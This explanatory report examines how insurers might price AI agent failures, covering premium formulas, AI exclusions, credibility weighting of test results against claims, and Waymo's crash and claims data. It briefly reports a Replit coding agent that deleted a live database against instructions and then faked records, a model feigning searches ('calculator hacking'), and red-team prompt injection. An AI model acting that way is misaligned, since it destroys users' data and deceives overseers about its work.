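# What evaluation evidence would let insurers price AI system failures

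## What an insurer needs to know before pricing AI failures

An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses that a policyholder suffers, in return for a fixed sum called the premium. It has to set the premium before anyone knows what the losses will be. It can do this with some confidence for house fires, car crashes and injuries at work, because it has decades of records of what such events cost. Businesses now want similar protection against losses caused by artificial intelligence, but there are almost no records of those losses.

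Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that take an instruction in ordinary language, form a plan and carry it out with little or no human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI failures in business. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit, told to change nothing, deleted a live database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The refund was a liability loss, meaning that the business owed money to somebody else. The deleted database was a first-party loss, because the damage was to the business's own data. A claimable failure is an AI failure that causes a loss the policy would pay for. Many AI mistakes never become claimable failures, because somebody notices in time or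 nobody loses any money.

### The parts of a premium

An actuary, the specialist who calculates premiums, starts by choosing an exposure unit, which is a unit of activity that could lead to a loss, such as a mile driven or a task completed. Frequency is the expected number of claims per exposure unit, and severity is the size of the loss when a claim occurs. Multiplying frequency by mean severity gives the pure premium, which is the expected loss per exposure unit before the insurer adds its expenses and profit.

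A hypothetical motor insurance company insures 10,000 cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, for a total of 120 million miles. Last year it paid 600 claims totaling $4.8 million.

- Frequency: 600 claims ÷ 120 million miles = 5 claims per million miles
- Mean severity: $4.8 million ÷ 600 claims = $8,000
- Pure premium: 5 ÷ 1,000,000 × $8,000 = 4 cents per mile, or $480 per car per year

A $480 premium would leave the insurer nothing for staff, commissions or profit, so it adds loadings. If expenses take 25 percent of the final premium and profit takes 5 percent, the pure premium is the remaining 70 percent, and the final premium is $480 ÷ 0.70, or about $686.

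Other loadings depend on whether losses arrive together and how uncertain the insurer's estimates are. A hailstorm can damage a thousand of those cars in one afternoon. The chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once is called accumulation risk, and the insurer must hold capital against it even if the yearly average stays the same. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, as distinct from chance under a known probability. With 600 claims, the motor insurer has little ambiguity, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency is about 4.6 to 5.4 claims per million miles. If it had seen only 6 claims in 1.2 million miles, its best estimate would still be 5 per million, but anything from about 2 to 11 would fit the data. The pure premium could then be under $200 per car or over $1,000, and uncertainty about severity would widen that range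 further.

Trout and colleagues sketch a premium for AI agents on the same plan:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Their "probability" is the frequency from the motor example. For exposure, they would like to use the volume of AI use, since a firm with one internal summarising tool may have the same revenue as a firm with fleets of customer-service agents. The terms for system specification and sector adjust the result for riskier or safer designs and industries. The formula has no term for ambiguity, so an insurer that distrusts its probability estimate has to charge for that doubt elsewhere, usually in a further loading.

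### Why AI agents lack a loss history

In motor insurance, every number above came from the insurer's loss history, meaning its past claims and the exposure that produced them. The method works because next year's cars, roads and drivers will closely resemble last year's, and there are many of them.

There are few AI claims so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, describing "very limited claim activity to date" on an October 2026 earnings call. Insurers also lack exposure data. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither include nor exclude AI, and many of the managers responsible for those policies never ask policyholders about it. Even if claims came in, an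 insurer without this data could not calculate their frequency, because it would have no exposure figure to divide them by.

More data would help only partly, because the insured system keeps changing. According to the figure Trout and colleagues use, the length of task that a coding agent can finish without human help doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. They estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars. A claim from two years ago therefore involves a system that the policyholder has probably replaced.

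Claims from one policyholder also don't easily predict claims from another. Two companies may use the same model to run voice agents that give financial advice, while only one filters the agent's answers and has staff monitor it. A premium based on their average claims would overcharge the careful company and undercharge the careless one. If careful companies then decline to buy, the insurer is left with the riskier ones, a problem known as adverse selection.

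### The market in late 2026

Coverage lawyers use the term "silent AI" for policies that cover AI losses only because nothing in them addresses AI. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that policies are now starting to address it, and compares this with the period twenty years ago when insurers found that ordinary property and liability policies were covering data breaches they had never priced. Both times, insurers first responded by writing exclusions. Lyons thinks the worry behind them is reasonable, because one badly calibrated vision system on a production line can pass a whole defective run before anyone looks, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

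The wording of the exclusions comes largely from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk. ISO drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, and in July 2025 it published a set of forms on generative AI for use from January 2026. The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, and so includes the language models inside AI agents. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that a building contractor who used AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

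These forms have spread quickly. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April news report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option of using a form. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and a lawyer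 expected no clear answer until policies came up for renewal.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Doyle, whose firm buys insurance for businesses, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Exclusions also make the risk harder to price later, because a loss outside the policy never becomes a paid claim and so adds nothing to the loss history.

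A few insurers sell explicit cover for AI failures. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists three specialist products. Munich Re's aiSure guarantees the performance of AI systems; Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025, requires continuing assessments of model quality; and Testudo, on sale since January 2026, focuses on the cost of lawsuits. CFC, a more general insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS describes this market as small, with maximum limits of $25–50 million per policyholder. These sellers have all had to price AI failures with little loss history, so they have had to rely on other information.

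### Four kinds of substitute evidence

Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re, which brokers reinsurance (insurance for insurers), described two options for underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and on what terms. They can look at lawsuits and try to estimate the frequency and severity of losses, or they can "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", as The Royal Gazette quoted him. Stress-testing covers several activities that yield quite different information.

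A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for comparing models. Because every model attempts the same tasks, an underwriter can use the scores to sort applicants roughly or to follow a trend. But the scores describe a model in general, and a business insures a whole system, which includes the model, its instructions and filters, the data it can reach and the people who supervise it.

A performance evaluation tests one particular system on tasks like those it will handle in use. Testers might ask an airline's chatbot several thousand realistic customer questions and count how often it makes up an answer. This is the only one of the tests meant to produce a failure rate under ordinary conditions.

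Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Testers write hostile prompts, or plant hidden instructions in a document the agent will read, and see how much damage they can cause. They learn how bad a failure can get, such as whether the agent will hand over customer records or move money without permission. The tests don't measure how often such failures would happen, because ordinary customers aren't trying to break the system and real attackers choose when to attack. Trout and colleagues also mention chaos testing, in which engineers break one component on purpose to see whether the fault spreads. It serves much the same purpose in pricing.

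Field incidents are failures that happened in use and were recorded in public databases, court filings or companies' own logs. They are closer to claims than any test is, because they involve real users and sometimes real losses. They are less useful for pricing because public databases rarely if ever give the cost in dollars, as Trout and colleagues note, and because a list of incidents does not show how many times the same systems worked without trouble.

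The proposal in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* matches this evidence to the parts of the premium roughly as follows.

| Part of the premium | Usual source in motor insurance | Proposed source for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Past claims per mile or per car | Performance evaluations, until claims data mature |
| Severity | Past claim payments | Costs of AI incidents and of similar human errors; red teaming for the upper end |
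| Exposure | Miles driven, number of cars | Usage records, such as the number of calls to a model |
| Accumulation loading | Models of storms and floods | Scenarios such as a failure at a shared model provider |

### The dispute over test results

Whether evaluations can measure the frequency of failures is contested. Trout and colleagues say that insurers can use scores from performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data". An actuarial table gives a rate for each kind of loss, and they argue that a good evaluation gives a rate for each kind of failure, based on simulated use instead of past events. They also see advantages over real claims data, because an evaluation tests the current version of the policyholder's own system, while a claims table would give an industry average.

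Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Three of the co-authors also work there. The company has an interest in persuading the industry that test results can support a price. The remaining authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, but only Trout endorses every claim in the report, according to a note in it.

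A month earlier, in June 2026, Gallagher Re had taken a much less favorable view of current testing in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report by Ed Pocock, its global head of cyber security. According to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), which covers the report, current evaluation methods were not designed for underwriting and do not suit it. Pocock argues that test scores show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while an insurer wants to know how it fails, how often, and whether many policyholders' systems would fail together. Without that knowledge, he expects insurers to charge extra for uncertainty and everyone to pay more. Gallagher Re also has a commercial interest, since it would broker the reinsurance for a larger AI market.

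The two reports disagree less than it may seem. Pocock mostly criticizes benchmarks, which Trout and colleagues also consider too blunt for pricing a specific deployment. According to Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, Gallagher Re instead recommends testing with realistic inputs, adversarial scenarios and repeated checks as models change, which is similar to performance evaluation and red teaming.

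It is still unclear whether a failure rate from even a well-made test can replace frequency in the premium formula. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer in 1 percent of test conversations will not produce a claim in 1 percent of real ones, and insurers can't work out the true proportion from the test. They would need to know the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast later claims. A motor insurer can use a long record of claims to check whether a driver's age predicts crashes. To do the same for AI agents, insurers would have to test many systems, insure them, and wait for enough claims to compare with the scores, while policyholders keep updating the systems.

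## Combining test results with claims by credibility weighting

An insurer that has covered an AI agent for a few months has two estimates of its claim frequency. One comes from tests before the policy began, and the other from the few claims since. The pricing formula from Trout and colleagues has no rule for moving from the first to the second as claims come in. Actuaries have such rules, which they call credibility theory. The basic form is a weighted average:

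Estimate = Z × own claims experience + (1 − Z) × other evidence

The credibility weight Z runs from 0 to 1, and most of the theory is about how to choose it.

### How many claims are enough

The oldest method is limited-fluctuation credibility, which O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on workers' compensation insurance. The actuary decides how steady an estimate has to be, then calculates how many claims are needed to make it that steady. A common requirement is that the number of claims should fall within 5 percent of its expected value 90 percent of the time.

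If claims arrive independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. An insurer that expects n claims therefore faces a standard deviation of √n. For large n the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 90 percent of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The requirement is met when those 1.645 standard deviations equal 5 percent of n:

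- 1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n
- √n = 1.645 ÷ 0.05 = 32.9
- n = 32.9² ≈ 1,082 claims

At 1,082 claims, the insurer sets Z, the weight on claims experience, to 1 and ignores all other evidence. A Society of Actuaries guide has a section deriving this well-known threshold. Raising the required probability from 90 to 95 percent increases the threshold to 1,537 claims.

The actuary divides the number of claims by the expected claim frequency to get the number of tasks needed. At one claim per 10,000 tasks, 1,082 claims would require about 10.8 million tasks. An agent that handles 1,000 customer conversations a day would need almost 30 years to reach that total, and its owner will replace it long before then.

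The requirement is probably higher, because one faulty update to an agent can cause many claims at once. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, multiplies the standard by the variance of the claim count divided by its mean. If every fault produced ten claims, that ratio would be 10, raising the standard to 10,820 claims. Uneven claim sizes also raise the standard when the insurer wants both pure premium and claim frequency to be steady. If claims are independent and the standard deviation of their sizes is three times the mean, the multiplier is 1 + 3², which again gives 10,820 claims, or about 108 million tasks.

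An insurer with fewer claims than the standard uses a square-root rule, Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082). The motor insurer with 600 claims gets a Z of 0.74. An AI agent with 4 claims gets 0.06, so 94 percent of the weight goes to other evidence.

OpenActTexts shows that the square-root rule limits the chance variation in the blended estimate by assuming that the other estimate has little or no error. This is reasonable when the other estimate is an average over a million similar drivers. But a failure rate from a test with simulated conversations could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the rule would give it the same 94 percent weight.

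### Weighing two uncertain estimates

In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published a method that allows for error on both sides. Suppose an insurer covers many AI agents whose true claim frequencies vary around a known average, and has seen one of them perform w tasks.

The agent's own record is unreliable because of chance. Its expected squared error is s² ÷ w, where s² is the chance variance of a single task. The group average is unreliable for a different reason, which is that this agent may not be typical. Its expected squared error is t², the variance of the true frequencies from one agent to another. A blend of the two has an expected squared error of

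Z² × (s² ÷ w) + (1 − Z)² × t²

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

Z = w ÷ (w + K), where K = s² ÷ t²

Bühlmann's original model assumed the same exposure in every period. He and Erwin Straub extended it in 1970 to allow exposure to vary, so it suits a business whose agent handles 2,000 tasks one month and 20,000 the next.

K is the noise in one agent's record, s², divided by the variance in true claim frequency between agents. After K tasks, an agent's own record and the group average get equal weight. At one claim per 10,000 tasks, s² is about 0.0001. If the agents' true frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.5 per 10,000, K is 0.0001 ÷ 0.00005², or 40,000 tasks, and an agent with 50,000 tasks gets a Z of 0.56. If the agents are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per 10,000, K is a million tasks and the same record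 gets a Z of 0.05.

An insurer with few AI claims can't measure that spread well, and a poor value of K can distort weights and predictions even in an established line. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, applied the method to the results of 96 US commercial motor insurers, with premium as the exposure unit. A single K for all the companies was 17,547. When Morris split them into thirds by size, K was 577 for the smallest third and 51,360 for the largest. A typical small company's record got a weight of 0.16 with the shared K and 0.85 with its own group's K. Where the shared K predicted a one-point difference between two small companies in later years, the actual difference averaged about four points. Morris's own model lets the weight vary with size and gives older years less influence.

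### Using a test as the other evidence

In motor insurance, the remaining weight of 1 − Z usually goes to the average for similar policyholders. No group of AI agents yet has enough claims to average, so an insurer could give that weight to a test's failure rate instead. The US Actuarial Standards Board (2014) defines credibility as the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a body of data in a given application, which doesn't limit the data to claims. But t² would then have to measure how far test results differ from claim frequencies in use, and an insurer can't learn that from the tests alone.

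The test can also enter as a prior distribution, which describes what the insurer believes about the frequency before it sees any claims. The usual choice for claim counts is a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and the insurer can think of them as α claims already seen in β tasks. Real experience then simply adds to both:

Estimated frequency = (α + claims) ÷ (β + tasks)

OpenActTexts shows that this gamma–Poisson model gives exactly the same answer as Bühlmann's formula, with K equal to β. The prior evidence therefore counts as much as K real tasks.

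The insurer still has to decide how many real tasks a simulated task is worth. Statisticians who combine old and new clinical trials have a similar problem, and one of their tools is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It starts from the likelihood, a function that shows how well each possible frequency fits the old data, and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. If testers find 20 failures in 100,000 simulated tasks, the likelihood of a frequency λ is proportional to

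λ²⁰ × e^(−100,000λ)

Raising that to the power of one tenth gives

λ² × e^(−10,000λ)

This is the likelihood for 2 failures in 10,000 tasks, so the failure rate is unchanged but has a tenth of the weight. *From priors to performance* (2026) gives the general rule that the old data are worth about the power times the number of observations. Each data set can have its own power, so an insurer could count tests of the current agent at one tenth and tests of its predecessor at one hundredth.

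### A customer-service agent

A hypothetical retailer wants to insure an agent that answers questions about orders and refunds. Before launch, testers give the agent 100,000 simulated tasks and find 20 claimable failures, or 2.0 per 10,000. The agent then handles 50,000 real tasks, which lead to 4 claims, or 0.8 per 10,000. The estimated claim frequency depends heavily on how much weight the test results get.

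| How the insurer counts the tests | What the tests add | Calculation | Z | Claims per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 20 claims in 100,000 tasks | 24 ÷ 150,000 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| At one tenth | 2 claims in 10,000 tasks | 6 ÷ 60,000 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Not at all | Nothing | 4 ÷ 50,000 | 1 | 0.8 |

The choice of discount for test results can double the price. If the agent will handle a million tasks next year and the average claim costs $2,000, the pure premium is $160,000 without the test results, $200,000 with them at one-tenth weight, and $320,000 with them at full weight.

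Counting the tests in full also makes the insurer look more certain than it should be. The 95 percent range for the frequency would be about 1.0 to 2.3 per 10,000, which excludes the 0.8 that the retailer has experienced. With the tests given one-tenth weight, the range is about 0.4 to 1.9.

The discount has less effect on the estimate when an agent has done either no real tasks or very many. Before the first real task, the estimate is 2.0 per 10,000 for any discount that leaves the tests some weight, because there is nothing else to average them with. After a million real tasks with claims still at 0.8 per 10,000, the estimate would be 0.91 with the tests counted in full and 0.81 with them counted at one tenth. Most AI agents will be between those two points for as long as they are in use.

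### Why more testing reaches a limit

Suppose the retailer offers more test evidence by running a million simulated tasks, and finds 200 failures. If the insurer counts them in full, the estimate rises to 1.94 per 10,000 and the real claims get a weight of only 0.05. But the extra tests only measure the simulation's failure rate more precisely. Simulated customers may ask harder questions than real ones, and in the real business staff may catch a wrong refund before anyone loses money, but running more simulated tasks won't show how large these effects are.

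A better model adds a variance term for the difference between test and use. With N simulated tasks, the test rate has an expected squared error of

s² ÷ N + d²

where d is the typical difference between an agent's failure rate in tests and its claim frequency in use. More testing shrinks s² ÷ N but leaves d² unchanged. Dividing s² by the whole expression gives E, the number of real tasks that the tests are worth, which can also be written as

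1 ÷ E = 1 ÷ N + d² ÷ s²

For the retailer's agent, s² is about 0.0002, because the test rate is 2 per 10,000. If d is about 1.4 claims per 10,000 tasks, d² ÷ s² is about 1 ÷ 10,000, so the tests can never be worth more than about 10,000 real tasks. The table assumes that testers find 2.0 failures per 10,000 tasks however long they continue.

| Simulated tasks | Real tasks they are worth | Z for the 50,000 real tasks | Claims per 10,000 tasks |
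|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 1 million | 9,901 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The first 10,000 simulated tasks count as much as 5,000 real ones, but going from 100,000 to a million adds the equivalent of only about 800 more real tasks. The one-tenth discount is therefore about right for 100,000 simulated tasks but gives far too much weight to a million.

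Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a law of the same form, starting instead from the accuracy of a power prior's predictions. Reznik measures the difference between old and new data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the agent's true frequencies were 2.0 per 10,000 in tests and 0.8 per 10,000 in use, the law would count the tests as equivalent to at most about 7,900 real tasks and set the best discount for 100,000 tests at 0.07. Reznik also shows that giving full weight to a large data set that doesn't match current conditions can do far more harm than having no outside data.

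An insurer should correct for any predictable difference between testing and real use before it discounts the test results, so that d² includes only the unpredictable part. Suppose 40 percent of the simulated tasks were refunds, with 4 failures per 10,000, and the other tasks had 0.67 per 10,000. If refunds make up only 25 percent of the real work, reweighting the results lowers the test rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar allowance for known differences in task mix when it bounds the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed. If tests of many agents consistently gave twice the claim frequency later seen in use, an insurer could also halve the test rate.

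### What data could set the discount

The retailer's own claims are too few to determine the discount. Four claims in 50,000 tasks are compatible with a true frequency from about 0.2 to 2.0 per 10,000. Under Reznik's law, each test would count in full at the top of that range, where the tests and real use agree, but at only about 2 percent at the bottom. Reznik finds that an order-of-magnitude estimate of the difference between tests and real use is good enough, but four claims don't provide one.

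Some statistical models estimate the discount along with the frequency. The standard version has a known flaw, as the title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) indicates. The estimated discount does not approach 1 even as two matching data sets grow. With only four claims, the result would depend mostly on the insurer's initial assumptions. A mixture prior, one of the alternatives in *From priors to performance*, offers some protection. The insurer splits its prior weight between the outside data and a vague distribution, and the vague part gains weight if the claims contradict the tests.

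An insurer needs a collection of agents, each with a test result and a claims record. The spread of the differences between the two would give an estimate of d². *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2024) mathematically links the discount to the variance between data sources, so an insurer with an estimate of one can calculate the other.

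OpenAI has published something close to this for misbehavior by its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rates of several kinds of misbehavior in these replies to predict the rates after the new model's release. The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with a public collection of older ones.

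Those factors roughly indicate how many claims a good simulation should count as. An estimate based on n claims has a relative standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √n. If a factor of 1.75 is taken as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, that standard deviation is about 0.56, the same as for an estimate based on about 3 claims. A factor of 2.44 corresponds to about 1 claim. By this estimate, a simulation of that quality counts as one to three claims, however many conversations it includes. The one-tenth discount for the retailer's agent counts the tests as 2 claims, which is within that range.

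This may be too generous. The same automated grader counted misbehavior before and after release, so the comparison doesn't show how often bad replies lead to paid claims. The worst prediction was also much further off than the average. For one model, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, and calculate that a perfect copy of the live environment would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. That would make a realistic test environment more valuable to an insurer than more tests.

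Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's predictions with the much simpler prediction that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An insurer with claims from an agent's previous version should probably give them some of the remaining weight, and rely more on tests when it expects a large change in the failure rate.

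### How banks combined scarce losses with outside data

Banks faced a similar shortage of data in the 2000s. The international Basel II rules let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, human error and system failure. The model had to use the bank's own losses, outside data, expert scenarios and information about its controls. Most banks had only a few large losses of their own.

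Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, report that banks often combined data sources with improvised weights, for example by averaging a bank's own loss frequency with an industry figure using a weight an expert had picked. They proposed calculating the weights at two levels instead. The estimate for each type of risk within a bank draws on data from the whole bank, and the bank's estimate draws on industry data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, uses a related structure for driverless cars, with weights of 0.12 to 0.46 on each city's own record.

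The worked example has ten types of risk at a bank, with ten losses each, all above $1 million, and estimates how quickly larger losses become rarer. The estimate for each risk type gives a weight of about 0.45 to its own record and the rest to the bank's average. The bank's average is itself adjusted, with a weight of about 0.78 on the bank's own data and the rest on an assumed industry figure. One risk type had suffered a $9 million loss, and its own data imply that about 5 percent of its losses above $1 million would exceed $10 million. Including data from the rest of the bank reduces that to about 0.5 percent, and adding the industry figure reduces it to about 0.3 percent. The lower estimate is an improvement if the $9 million loss was bad luck, but a serious mistake if that part of the bank really is more dangerous. An insurer could similarly underestimate severe losses from a poorly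 supervised AI agent by pooling its data with data from well-supervised ones.

The raw loss frequencies in outside data were not comparable, because commercial databases typically recorded only losses above $1 million, while groups of banks that shared data recorded losses from around $10,000. Bühlmann and colleagues also warn that the records probably have a survival bias, and their model does not correct for such biases.

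Their use of expert opinion suggests another role for AI tests. The experts in the model only judge how risks compare, for instance that one should produce twice as many losses as another, and the loss data determine the overall level. Similarly, if one agent fails twice as often as another in the same test, an insurer could assume twice the claim frequency and use the combined claims of all its policyholders to set the level. Any error that inflated every agent's test result by the same factor would then cancel out. The method would still fail if the tests ranked the agents in the wrong order, and it needs claims from enough policyholders to set the level.

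## Automated driving, where miles, crashes and claims are counted

Insuring driverless taxis is closer to ordinary motor insurance than insuring any other use of AI. Their exposure is measured in miles, US law requires their operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has published its insurance claims. Its record makes it possible to compare crash counts with the claims that followed, which nobody can yet do for AI agents.

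### Eleven claims in 25 million miles

In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. They treated a liability claim as a sign that the insured driver was at fault. Waymo's cars had driven 25.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over those miles.

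A study of Waymo's cars found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims per mile than for human drivers. The human figures came from Swiss Re data on over 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles, according to Waymo (2024). In an earlier, smaller study of 3.8 million miles, the researchers adjusted the human claim frequency by zip code to match the places where Waymo operated. Without such an adjustment, differences between places could look like differences between drivers.

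Some of that advantage might have come from Waymo's cars being newer, so the researchers also compared them with recent human-driven cars that had driver-assistance features. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

At these percentages, human drivers would have had roughly 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But an insurer needs the claim frequency, and eleven claims give only a rough estimate of it: 0.43 claims per million miles, with a 95 percent range of about 0.22 to 0.78. For bodily injury alone, the top of the range is about 30 times the bottom. By the 1,082-claim standard, Waymo's record would get a credibility weight of 0.10 and would need about 2.5 billion miles to reach full credibility.

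Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. Its latest safety comparison found 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than for human drivers, but it counted crashes regardless of fault and did not measure claims. Jang and a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), both published in mid-2026, still cite the 2024 work for claims. If claim frequency has stayed the same, the longer record would contain about 118 claims and get a weight of 0.33.

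In 2016, when such distances seemed out of reach, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND argued in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not show driverless cars to be safe. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a company would need to drive that far without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

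The same calculation requires far fewer miles for common claims. Human drivers have about four liability claims per million miles, so fewer than a million claim-free miles would show that a fleet did better. An insurer can therefore learn about minor collisions early, but it may wait many years for good evidence on deaths, which can produce its most expensive claims.

### From crash reports to claims

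An insurer without claims data could turn to crash reports. Since 2021, a standing order from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, used these reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Most of the work went into deciding which reports to count.

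The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported every Cruise crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 241 more, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. Some of the excluded incidents involved a parking gate arm hitting the car. The researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them (22 percent).

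Fifty of those 159 involved Cruise vehicles, but the researchers couldn't calculate a frequency for Cruise because it had not published its mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

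Together with the claims study, these figures give three different frequencies for the same company.

| Events per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports, after cleaning | 7.4 | No equivalent |
| Police-reportable crashes (police-reported for humans) | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Liability claims | 0.43 | About 4 |

An insurer that treated every federal report as a claim would have overestimated Waymo's claim frequency by a factor of 17. Applying human drivers' ratio of claims to crashes would have overestimated it nearly threefold, because human drivers have about one liability claim for each police-reported crash, while Waymo has about one for every three. These ratios are approximate because the studies cover somewhat different periods and roads.

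Fault probably explains much of the difference. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes. In 28 of the 64, the Waymo car was stopped before the crash.

The reporting rules have changed too. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact with the vehicle. An amendment then set minimum levels of property damage for reporting, closer to those for police reports. Waymo (2025) notes the change in its published data. An insurer that missed the change could mistake a drop in reports for safer driving.

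Crash reports are even less informative about severity. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light impact can cause an unusually large repair bill. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which reduces injuries. If Waymo carries passengers on a larger share of its miles, injury claims per mile could rise even if the cars drive no differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, wants credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before insurers charge different rates for automated miles.

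### How much weight a city's record gets

Jang used the federal reports to study how an insurer might set rates city by city. The data cover 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in the same four cities. Jang warns that these are reported crashes, which an insurer would need to replace with liability claims before filing a rate.

The federal file contains no mileage, so Jang used Waymo's published totals to estimate about 116 million miles for the period. Jang then divided these miles among the cities according to each city's share of Waymo's total driverless miles up to December 2025.

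Jang then calculated how much weight each city's own record should get against the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. The weights range from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix. A city would need about 56 million miles for its own record to count as much as the average. Austin's own rate was 10.15, but its low weight brings the estimate down to 6.12.

These weights are surprisingly low for so many crashes. If chance were the only source of noise, Austin's 74 crashes would be enough for a weight of about 0.9. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions, and that variation was far more than chance alone would produce.

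The mileage estimate is a weak point. Phoenix has had driverless taxis the longest, so its share of all miles ever driven is larger than its share of recent miles, while the reverse is true for Austin. City totals from EVMagz for June 2025 and from Waymo for December show that Austin added about 7.5 million miles in those six months. Jang's Austin estimate for the whole period, which is four months longer, is only 7.3 million.

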